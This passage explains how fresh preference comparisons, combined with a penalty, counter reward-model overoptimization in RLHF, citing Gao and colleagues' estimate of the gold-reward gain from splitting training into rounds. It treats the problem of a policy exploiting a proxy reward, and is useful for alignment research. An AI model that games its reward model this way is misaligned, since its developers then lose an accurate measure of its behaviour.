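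Developers can also combine the penalty with fresh comparisons of the policy's latest responses, as Bai and colleagues did. Unlike the penalty, these comparisons repair the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that the constants in their formula stay the same across rounds and that the distances d add up. Dividing a distance d into k rounds then adds b d log k to the gold reward. At the distance where the gold reward from a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. They expected the formula to break down for very short rounds and left finding that point to later work.
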